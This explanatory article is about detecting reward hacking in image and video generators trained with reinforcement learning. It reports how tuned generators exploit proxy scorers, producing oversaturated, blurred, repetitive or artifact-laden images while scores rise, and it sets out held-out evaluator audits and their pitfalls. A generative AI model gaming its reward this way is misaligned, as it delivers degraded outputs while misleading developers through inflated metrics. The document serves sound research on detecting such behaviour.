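# Detecting reward hacking in image and video generators with held-out evaluators and human raters

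## How a generator comes to exploit its reward

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators first learn from large collections of captioned pictures and clips. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces outputs, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every training image. Reward hacking, or reward over-optimization, occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as scores increasing while humans judge the images to be worse.

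Training the scorer on more human votes has not removed the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev separately against two scorers. One was PickScore, a public scorer that predicts human votes. They had fitted the other to about five million votes from the Arena leaderboard, where users compare pairs of outputs blind. Both times, the reward kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined.

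### From noise to a scored image

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. In pre-training, a flow model's developers mix a real image x₀ with random noise x₁ in varying proportions, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and train a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction, using the text prompt as an input at each step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a common test model, takes 40 steps by default.

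Reinforcement learning needs varied samples to learn from, but a flow model's sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added fresh noise at every step, with a correction term that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. This let them apply group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm used to train language models. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

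A round of training begins with a group of images for one prompt; He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use 24. The scorer grades each finished image, and the algorithm converts each score Rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

It then changes the network's weights to make the steps that led to above-average images more probable and the steps that led to below-average images less probable, while limiting the size of each update. Because the score applies only to the finished image, every step that led to it receives the same advantage.

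Other methods, such as ReFL and DRaFT, follow the reward's gradient instead. If the scorer is a differentiable network, software can calculate which small changes to the generator's weights would raise the score, and training makes those changes directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a hypothesis from earlier work that this direct access to the gradient makes such methods more prone to hacking.

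### What each kind of score measures

Preference models are the most general scorers. HPS and PickScore start from CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and ImageReward starts from a similar network called BLIP. Their developers train the network on pairs of images for the same prompt, each labeled with a human vote, by minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score and σ the logistic function. The loss is small when the image that people preferred scores clearly higher. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) identifies a weakness in combining fidelity to the prompt, correct objects, layout and visual finish into a single number per image, because a gain in finish can then offset a missing object. Ban and colleagues make the related point that the votes carry little information about whether an image includes every requested item.

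Aesthetic predictors are narrower. The usual one is a small network on top of CLIP's image features. It doesn't use the prompt, so an attractive image scores well even if it shows the wrong thing.

Rule-based rewards, by contrast, check only specific features of an image. GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about object counts, colours and positions, runs an object detector over the image. In the Flow-GRPO version, the counting reward is 1 − |N_generated − N_requested| / N_requested, so three giraffes in place of four score 0.75. For colour and position, a correct count earns part of the reward and the correct attribute earns the rest. Text-rendering rewards use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the lettering in the image. They count the edits needed to turn it into the requested string, divide by the string's length, and subtract the result from 1, so two wrong letters in a ten-letter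 sign give 0.8. Neither formula has a term for background, lighting or sharpness.

A VLM judge is a vision-language model that answers questions about an image or grades it as instructed. Ban and colleagues had a language model break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, and the reward is the share that the judge answers yes. This reward covers prompt detail far better than a preference score does, but only the details included in the questions. Their first checklist covered whether requested things were present, and they had to write a second for things that should be absent. Judges can also be noisy. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of virtual try-on (dressing a photographed person in a new garment), the judge's explicit lists of errors varied sharply between nearly identical images.

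Video scorers usually rate several qualities separately. VideoReward, as *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes it, has separate outputs for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. An output may not measure what its label says. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a motion scorer that was given greyscale clips because it otherwise favoured particular colours.

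He and colleagues trace hacking to two weaknesses in these scores. A preference model is accurate only for images like those in its training data, and tuning pushes the generator away from them. A rule measures only one attribute, so the others can get worse. The GRPO formula adds a third weakness by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that CLIP and HPS scores hardly differ among images for one prompt. After the division, scores of 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282 yield the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so training may respond to noise as strongly as to a real difference. He and colleagues dropped the division in a run on the text-reading reward and measured the results with HPSv3, a preference model not used in training. The HPSv3 score rose from 8.11 to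 8.32, but the generator had scored 9.70 before reward tuning. The division therefore seems to be a fairly small contributor to hacking.

### What goes wrong in the pictures

The reward largely determines which part of the picture deteriorates. When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, its images drifted towards vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and then became unrealistically saturated. *NormGuard* (2026) also lists over-sharpening and unnatural lighting for both PickScore and HPS. Preference rewards can also make a generator's images look alike. After Liu and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on PickScore without any restraint, different random seeds gave nearly the same image. Ban and colleagues also found garbled text that the prompt had not requested and photorealistic images in response to prompts for cartoons.

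When a generator is trained on a rule-based reward, the background typically deteriorates. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that tuning on GenEval alone produced the right objects but simplified or removed the backgrounds, sometimes very early in training. With the text-reading reward, He and colleagues got storefronts with legible signs, but the images were noisy and the backgrounds blurred. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also reports gigantic lettering under text rewards and, in other settings, blank images.

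The symptoms of exploiting a VLM judge vary with how the judge is asked to score. In the try-on study, asking for one overall grade produced heightened colour and contrast, while pass/fail criteria produced washed-out fabric, probably because a smooth surface shows fewer pattern errors. Structural artifacts, which are local errors of form such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket, appeared under every reward that Hong and colleagues tried. In video, motion can also stop. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) reports that a measure of movement fell from 54.17 to 2.78 after tuning on a video reward. Unlike that measurement, most of these descriptions come from researchers who looked through samples, and they do not establish how often a symptom occurs.

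### A definition with an unobservable term

He and colleagues define the phenomenon formally. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and J(π, R) the average reward that a generator π earns under R. The proxy is hackable with respect to the base model π_ref if

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, R̃).

In other words, at least one generator that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the base model. The definition comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which also requires the proxy and true reward to correlate on the base model's own outputs. The *GARDO* version omits this condition. Without it, any absurd score would count as hacked, including the true reward with its sign reversed. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive as people do. Optimization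 finds a policy in which the controlled cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moves freely and average speed rises, but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

The comparison with the base model sets a deliberately low bar: a tuned generator has hacked its reward if it is worse than the base model, but not if it is merely mediocre. Looking for a proxy that is safe in principle does not help. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that over the set of all stochastic policies this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. The practical question is whether the generator from a particular run is worse than its base model at the point where training stopped.

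The definition can't be applied directly because R is not observable. If developers could compute it, they would train on it. In a language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model to stand in for R and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train on the large model for comparison because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization. For images, He and colleagues replace R with a panel of scores not used in training, an approach known as cross-reward evaluation.

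Whether a model counts as hacked then depends on which measure stands in for the true reward. Hong and colleagues describe all their tuned versions of Janus-Pro as hacked, because the images had visible artifacts and scores fell on measures outside the family of the reward used for tuning. Yet on WISE, a benchmark that combines consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, the untuned 1B model scored 0.278, the HPS-tuned one 0.359 and the one tuned on an object detector 0.329. The realism component also rose. If WISE were the true reward, none of these runs would meet the formal definition of hacking. Averages can also hide failures. Liu and colleagues report very little hacking overall but mention that it occurs for certain prompts.

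### Trade-offs and failed runs

A lower score on one metric is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because it can come from an ordinary trade-off between goals that partly conflict. Liang and colleagues' results show such a trade-off. They tuned SD3.5-M on GenEval, HPS and a CLIP score together and reached 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPS, compared with 0.976 and 0.364 when they tuned on each reward separately. The base model scored 0.201 and 0.175 in their set-up, so the joint run kept most of the gain from each separate run.

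Training can also break down, in which case the proxy itself fails to rise. DDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, diverged in the same study when the reward was GenEval or text reading. Liu and colleagues got zero reward when they injected too much noise during sampling. Images from such runs may look as bad as hacked ones, so the training curve is the first thing to check. Some cases remain unclear. Hong and colleagues plot their HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. If the HPS score was among those metrics, the collapse was a breakdown, regardless of what happened before it.

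### The KL penalty

The standard restraint is a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. Training then maximizes the average of R̃ minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart their output distributions are. For flow models, this divergence reduces to a scaled squared distance between the velocities that the two networks predict. He et al. use the known solution to this objective to show what the penalty can achieve. The ideal generator produces an image x with probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(R̃(x)/β). Suppose the base model makes two images equally often and their proxy scores differ by 0.1. The higher-scoring image becomes about 7 times as frequent as the other with β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as frequent with β = 0.01. A larger β reduces this preference but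 never reverses it, so if the proxy gives the worse image the higher score, the tuned generator still produces that image more often.

The penalty can preserve image quality without lowering final GenEval accuracy. Liu and colleagues raised that accuracy from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without it. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the run without the penalty fell to 2.77, and the penalized run stayed at 4.01. However, the penalty slows training. In He and colleagues' comparison, after 2,000 steps each, the penalized run had reached only 0.81 on GenEval, against 0.94 for the run without the penalty.

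Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents hacking or only postpones it. Liu and colleagues argue that it differs from early stopping, because their penalized run reached the same reward without losing quality. But Liang and colleagues report that penalized and unpenalized runs show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. Liu and colleagues support their claim with quality scores, while Liang and colleagues rely on visual comparison and used a different training algorithm. The evidence therefore leans towards Liu and colleagues for the faults that their scores register, which very likely include noise and blur but may not include the disappearance of a background.

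## Training on one score and auditing with others

In cross-reward evaluation, a developer tunes a generator on one score and then grades its output with several others. If the training score rises and the others fall below the base model's level, the generator has probably exploited its reward. The evaluators are mostly public networks, so a developer can repeat the audit at every checkpoint without hiring raters. The audit's usefulness depends on how strictly the developer kept the evaluators out of training and on which models the auditor compares.

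### The steps of an audit

Before training, the developer finalizes the proxy reward, including the weights of any combined scores, and sets aside evaluators and prompts that will not be used in training. When prompts come from templates, the training set can still contain near-duplicates of the test prompts. Liu and colleagues generated their GenEval training prompts with the benchmark's own scripts, so they treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt and removed such variants of the test prompts from the training set. They measured general image quality on DrawBench, a separate benchmark with a wide range of prompts.

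The developer then scores the base model on every measure, using the same prompts and sampler settings as for the tuned model. Published baselines are a poor substitute because they vary between papers. For the untuned SD3.5-M, He and colleagues report an ImageReward score of 0.83, Liu and colleagues report 0.87, and Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, report 1.06. The gap is proportionally wider on HPSv2, the second version of HPS. On prompts from the PickScore dataset, Wang and colleagues measured 0.293, and Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, measured 0.210. The worst HPSv2 score Wang and colleagues found after tuning SD3.5-M was 0.236, which is a loss from their own baseline but would look like a gain over the *Flow-DPPO* baseline.

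During training, the developer saves checkpoints and scores each one with both the proxy and the reserved evaluators. The scored images should come from the sampler that users will run. Flow-GRPO generates its training images in 10 steps to save time but uses 40 for testing. Scoring the 10-step images would make it hard to tell flaws caused by tuning from flaws caused by using fewer steps.

The auditor then looks for the point where the reserved scores start to fall while the proxy keeps rising. In a recent example, Ping and colleagues tuned FLUX2-klein-base-9B on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, with 20,000 synthetic prompts, and tracked PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score on unrelated prompts. Under every training method they tried, the three reserved scores rose at first and then declined as training went on. A single measurement would have missed either the early gain or the later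 decline.

A generator can pass the turning point and still score above the base model. Suppose a reserved score starts at 9.7, peaks at 10.2 and ends at 9.9. The final generator still beats the base model, so it does not meet the formal definition of hacking, but the last part of training made it worse.

Scores on unrelated prompts can also fall because of what Ping and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. A generator trained only on prompts about object counts and positions may get worse on other prompts, even if its reward has no flaw to exploit. To distinguish this from reward hacking, an auditor can also use the reserved evaluators to score images from prompts like those used in training. If those images have also deteriorated, forgetting is not the whole explanation.

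### How a reserved score leaks

A reserved score is no longer held out once it influences which model the developer ends up with. The developer might add it to the reward or, less obviously, use it to set the KL coefficient, decide when to stop training, or choose the best checkpoint.

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the highest HPSv3 score. Every measurement contains some error, so the chosen checkpoint is likely to be one whose error raised its score. The choice also favours images with faults that HPSv3 overlooks. Picking one of 20 checkpoints is still optimization against HPSv3, though much weaker than thousands of gradient steps. If the developer then reports the chosen checkpoint's HPSv3 score, it will tend to overstate the checkpoint's quality.

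Human inspection can leak into training in the same way. Two earlier tuning methods, DDPO and AlignProp, rely on early stopping. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this is hard to scale because someone has to watch the images. A developer who stops a run when the images begin to look bad also can't use the same visual impression as independent evidence that the images are good.

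He and colleagues list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but their method, GARDO, uses both during training to decide which images receive the KL penalty. After GARDO training on GenEval, the aesthetic score was 5.09, compared with 5.07 for the base model, and ImageReward was 0.95, compared with 0.83. HPSv3, which was not used in training, was lower than the base model's, at 9.27 compared with 9.70. The use of the first two metrics in training may not explain why they rose while HPSv3 fell, because CLIPScore, a CLIP-based measure of how well an image matches its prompt, also rose without having been used. Even so, the aesthetic and ImageReward scores cannot count as independent evidence for GARDO. They remain usable for the plain GRPO runs in the same paper, which did not use them in training.

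A partial remedy is to monitor training with one evaluator and report results with others. Wang and colleagues tracked PickScore during their GenEval and text-rendering runs, then reported final results on the reward models HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. These evaluators are not fully independent of PickScore. HPSv2, like PickScore, is a CLIP-based preference model, so stopping a run at its best PickScore would probably have raised its HPSv2 score too.

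### From DRaFT to cross-reward generalization

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) ran an early form of this test on DRaFT, a method that follows the reward's gradient. They checked separately whether gains carried over to new prompts and to a new scorer. For "prompt generalization", they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with one set of prompts and measured HPSv2 on another. For "reward generalization", they tuned on PickScore and measured HPSv2. They found that the gains transferred well across prompts and fairly well across rewards.

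Clark and colleagues detected hacking by looking at the images, not with these tests. As they kept tuning the generator on an aesthetic predictor, it produced very similar high-scoring images. They also noticed that a model tuned on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score together sometimes produced elaborate pictures for prompts that called for a simple style. An evaluator that also favours detail would be unlikely to penalize this.

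Testing on new prompts is different from testing with a new scorer. When Ping and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on several rewards with Flow-GRPO, its PickScore rose by 4.09 points on GenEval2 prompts and by 2.08 on unrelated ones. PickScore appears to have been one of the rewards in that run. If so, the second figure shows that about half of the gain carried over to unfamiliar prompts, but not whether people would see an improvement.

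In 2024, Zhang and colleagues made the idea an explicit measure of over-optimization, which they called cross-reward generalization. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score and evaluated it with ImageReward, then tuned on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, and finally tuned on PickScore and evaluated with HPSv2. They plotted the held-out score against the training reward, so each run appears as a curve over the course of training. They repeated the aesthetic test on animals absent from the training prompts, and their own method kept its advantage.

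Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 2 and with 100 weight updates per round of sampling. The more frequent updates raised the reward faster but led to more over-optimization at a given reward level. Plotting results against reward revealed this problem, which a normal learning curve, plotted against training time, would hide. However, their criterion for over-optimization is looser than the formal definition, because it counts a slow rise in the reserved score as a symptom, as well as a fall. A fall is stronger evidence, since a slow rise may only mean that the two scores measure somewhat different things.

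### Task accuracy against picture quality in Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues applied the same approach to a newer generator, SD3.5-M. They tuned it on three rewards, with and without the KL penalty, and graded the results on DrawBench. In the table below, the task score comes from each task's own test prompts, and the other columns are DrawBench scores.

| Reward used in tuning | KL penalty | Task score (before → after) | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
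|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text reading | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text reading | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
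| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Tuning on either of the two rule-based rewards without the penalty lowered all five DrawBench scores, and ImageReward fell by about half when the reward was GenEval. With the penalty, the three scores that predict preferences rose above the base model's level, while the two image-quality scores, aesthetic and DeQA, ended slightly below it.

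In the PickScore runs, the same audit missed a visible fault. Without the penalty, all five scores rose even though different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that image quality held up on these measures because they overlap with PickScore. The overlap is greatest in the PickScore column, where only the prompts were new. But overlap probably does not fully explain why the panel missed the collapse in diversity. Each evaluator grades one image at a time, so a hundred copies of a good picture receive the same average as a hundred different pictures of equal quality. Adding more evaluators of this kind would not help, because detecting the collapse requires a measure that compares the outputs with one another.

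### A gold score made of models

An audit with several evaluators often needs a single figure to plot against the proxy. Wang and colleagues built one from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divided each score by the base model's score and averaged the three ratios, which sets the base model at 1.00. They call the result a gold score, a term for the measure used as the truth in an audit, but this score is itself computed from the outputs of reward models.

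After Flow-GRPO training without a KL penalty, SD3.5-M's gold score was 0.84 when the reward was GenEval and 0.88 when it was text reading, while the proxy score reached 0.94 in both runs. Flux.1-dev, another generator, had gold scores of 0.88 and 0.96 on the same two rewards after training with DanceGRPO, a related method. Wang and colleagues describe the image quality as having collapsed completely, and the DanceGRPO images had horizontal and vertical stripes, so a gold score of 0.96 does not mean that a generator has kept 96% of its quality.

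Part of the difficulty comes from averaging ratios. Preference models learn only from differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves a model equally accurate but changes the ratios. In the text-reading run, ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.82, a ratio of 0.77, which accounts for more than 60% of the total shortfall in the three ratios. Adding one point to every ImageReward score would change that ratio to 0.88 and raise the gold score from 0.88 to about 0.92. The direction of such a composite is therefore more informative than its size, though even the direction can depend on the scales when the components disagree.

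The PickScore run is a more serious problem because its gold score rose to 1.16 even though Wang and colleagues found clear signs of hacking in the images. Faces were almost identical across random seeds, and bodies had distorted proportions. The identical faces repeat the failure in Liu and colleagues' audit. The bad proportions are harder to excuse because they are visible in a single image. At least on average, whatever PickScore had improved raised the three gold models' scores more than the distorted anatomy lowered them.

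Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs of samples on GenEval and on text reading. The raters preferred images from GRPO-Guard, the researchers' own method, to those from the standard methods, which agrees with the gold scores. However, the comparison covered the two tasks in which the gold score fell and omitted PickScore, where the gold score rose even though the images looked hacked. Because each comparison was between two tuned generators, the raters' choices support the ranking of the two methods but do not show whether either generator was worse than the base model.

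### Plain GRPO on two rewards

He et al. report results for plain GRPO that allow a complete, small-scale audit. They trained SD3.5-M without a KL penalty, once for 600 steps on the text-reading reward and once for 2,000 steps on GenEval. They then evaluated both runs with five scores that neither had used in training.

| Score | Base model | Trained on text reading | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
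| Text accuracy (OCR) | 0.58 | **0.93** | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.95** |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| Aesthetic | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

The figures in bold are the proxies. In the text-reading run, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the other four held-out scores fell too. GenEval also dropped from 0.63 to 0.52, so the generator became worse at drawing the right objects as it became better at rendering text. Since every measure not used in training fell, this is about as strong evidence of hacking as automatic scores can provide.

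The reserved scores moved less uniformly in the GenEval run. HPSv3 fell much further, to 6.73, and three others also fell, but CLIPScore rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4. The rise may be genuine, since CLIPScore and GenEval both measure how well an image follows its prompt, or it may be noise, since He and colleagues report no margin of error. An auditor who had reserved only CLIPScore would have passed a generator whose images He and colleagues describe as noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

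Which run did more damage also depends on the score used. HPSv3 fell by 2.97 points in the GenEval run and 1.59 in the text-reading run, but ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic score all fell further in the text-reading run. Most evaluators can therefore rate both generators below the base model and still rank the two differently. An audit that reports only one evaluator would not show this difference.

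The measured damage depends heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all trained SD3.5-M on GenEval using GRPO with no KL penalty, and all reached 0.94 or 0.95. ImageReward fell by 0.43, 0.10 and 0.21 respectively. Liu and colleagues measured it on DrawBench prompts and Wang and colleagues on PickScore's validation prompts, which probably explains some of the difference. Quality fell in all three cases, but none of the results gives a general figure for how much quality a model loses in reaching a GenEval score of 0.95.

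### Comparing runs at the same reward

Comparing two training methods takes more care than comparing one with the base model, because one method may have learned less than the other. For example, two of He and colleagues' text-reading runs differed only in the KL penalty. Both lasted 600 steps and omitted the division by the standard deviation. Without the penalty, the generator reached an accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 8.32. With a coefficient of 0.01, its accuracy was 0.86 and its HPSv3 score was 9.89, above the base model's 9.70.

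The penalized run may hack less at any given accuracy, or its accuracy may only have risen less, in which case its quality would also drop once it reached 0.92. The matching pair of GenEval runs has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. HPSv3 was 6.91 without the penalty and 10.17 with it, but the penalized run had also made much less progress on GenEval.

To separate the two explanations, an auditor compares checkpoints with equal proxy scores. In the text-reading example, the auditor would measure HPSv3 at the checkpoint where the unpenalized run passed 0.86 accuracy. A value near 9.9 would suggest that the penalty only slowed training, while a much lower value would show that it protected quality. The endpoints alone are not enough to tell which is true. A straight line from the base model to the end of the unpenalized run gives an HPSv3 score of about 8.6 at that accuracy, which would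 suggest that the penalty protected quality. But reserved scores can rise before they fall, as they did in Ping and colleagues' runs, so the real value could be considerably higher.

Training the slower run for longer is another way to match the rewards. Liu and colleagues did this, and their two runs finished with nearly equal text-reading scores. Differences in progress therefore cannot explain why the penalized generator scored higher on all five DrawBench measures.

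The same method can be used to compare training algorithms. In Wang and colleagues' text-reading runs, Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard reached similar training scores of 0.94 and 0.93, but their gold scores were 0.88 and 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also matched rewards, visually comparing images from the same random seed with aesthetic scores within 0.1 of 7. DDPO and AlignProp gave more repetitive styles, backgrounds and sunlight than Zhang and colleagues' method. Because the scores were matched, the difference is not due to one method having pushed the score further, although a few images from one seed are a small sample.

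An audit result at one reward level may not hold at a higher one. After 600 steps of training on the text-reading reward, GARDO had an accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75, slightly above the base model's. After 1,400 steps, its accuracy had reached 0.96, but its HPSv3 score had dropped to 9.51, slightly below the base model's.

Matching runs by proxy score becomes unreliable near the top of a bounded reward. GenEval and text accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a generator that has reached 0.95 can keep changing for many more steps while its proxy score barely moves. Two runs with the same score may have trained for very different numbers of steps near that limit. For such rewards, an auditor should compare the held-out scores at the first checkpoint where each run reaches the chosen level, and again at the end of training.

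## Why held-out scores disagree

After He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on GenEval, CLIPScore rose slightly while HPSv3 fell by about 30%. Such disagreements are common, often because the evaluators measure different qualities and an image can improve on one while getting worse on another. Agreement can also mislead. Two scores may rise together because the evaluators use the same encoder, the network that turns an image into numerical features, or were trained on similar votes, and all the evaluators can miss the same fault.

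### Gains that stay within one family of scores

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, HPS plus the detector, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked eight metrics. HPS, PickScore, DeQA and the aesthetic predictor measure appearance or general appeal. The detector, ORM and VQAScore measure agreement with the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both. VQAScore is based on the probabilities a vision-language model assigns to its possible answers.

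Training on the detector or ORM raised the score used as the reward but clearly lowered HPS, DeQA and the aesthetic score. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains, although the images remained oversaturated. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Results were similar for the larger, 7B version of Janus-Pro, where detector training also raised ORM but did not improve HPS, DeQA or the aesthetic score.

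An auditor who held out only the aesthetic score would therefore have passed the HPS run, while one who held out only the detector would have failed it. PickScore is more informative than either because, like HPS, it is a CLIP-based preference model. If HPS training had produced images that people like better, PickScore should have risen too. It did not, which is better evidence of hacking than the fall in the detector score, because an image can become more appealing while showing fewer of the requested objects.

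According to the panel labels on Hong and colleagues' poster, each curve covers a single category of prompt. For the 1B model, the HPS curve comes from prompts about objects, the detector curve from prompts about spatial relations and the ORM curve from prompts about colour. The metrics could therefore disagree partly because they were measured on different kinds of prompt.

### Shared encoders and shared votes

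HPS, PickScore, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP. If CLIP's features barely encode a defect, a small network on top of them, such as the aesthetic predictor, can't recover it. HPS and PickScore adjust CLIP during training, so they could in principle learn to detect the defect, but only if the votes they are trained on reflect it.

The votes also share weaknesses. *HPSv3* (2025) compares the datasets behind HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward and finds that all three often have more than 100 images for one prompt. The resulting models were trained on some prompts far more than others, and they may make similar errors on the rarer ones.

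Shared origins can also cause false alarms. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that preference models fine-tuned from CLIP and BLIP underrate richly detailed images of high aesthetic value. If tuning added detail that people like, several of these models might lower their scores together. This finding seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues' observation that training on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score made pictures more elaborate than the prompt called for. The models may reward some kinds of ornament and undervalue other kinds of detail.

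A short calculation shows how much a panel loses when its members make similar errors. Suppose k evaluators have errors of equal variance σ², and any two of those errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If four evaluators each have variance σ² and their scores have an illustrative correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average score is 0.7σ². Two fully independent evaluators would do better, at 0.5σ². Adding more evaluators with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 0.6σ², and averaging does not remove a bias that they all share.

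One safeguard is to leave out any metric whose encoder is related to the reward. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. Their method adds a second reward for keeping the outputs varied or close to the base model's, and some versions compute that reward with pretrained encoders. If a metric uses the same encoder as a version's reward, or a closely related one, they count its result as neither a win nor a loss for that version. The rule depends on which encoder the metric runs on, which can vary for the same metric. DreamSim diversity can run on either of two encoders, and their main results use the one that they had not used to train any version.

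Passaro and colleagues wrote the rule for measures of diversity and drift, but it also applies to preference scores. In the HPS run on Janus-Pro, it excludes the aesthetic score, the only metric besides HPS that clearly rose. It also excludes PickScore, although PickScore's failure to rise is still informative. An evaluator related to the proxy should err in the proxy's favour, so a rise in its score is weak evidence of improvement, and a failure to rise is stronger evidence than usual against it.

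Using different encoders doesn't guarantee that evaluators are independent. In the PickScore run that Liu and colleagues audited, the rule would leave DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, all of which rose even though the images had become nearly identical. Evaluators can also be connected through the rest of the pipeline. Ban and colleagues built their Arena reward model on Qwen3.6-27B, the same vision-language model that answers their checklist questions during training. They wrote the questions with two Gemini models and used a third to judge the tuned generators. Their human test is also linked to training, since its voters use the platform that supplied the reward model's votes.

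### The test on 202 image pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether existing scorers notice structural artifacts. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, and human annotators judged that one has an artifact and the other has none. A scorer gets 1 point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
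|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between about 43% and 57% in 95 of 100 repetitions. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so this test provides no evidence that either responds to artifacts. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA fall below it, which means they scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain.

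Grounding DINO and ORM have a different weakness. They gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, probably because a bent racket still counts as a racket. When their scores differed, Grounding DINO was right 78% of the time and ORM 74%. UnifiedReward was also right in 78% of the pairs where its scores differed, close to ArtifactReward's 80%. Those may have been the easier pairs, but much of ArtifactReward's lead over UnifiedReward comes from giving the two images different scores in nearly every pair.

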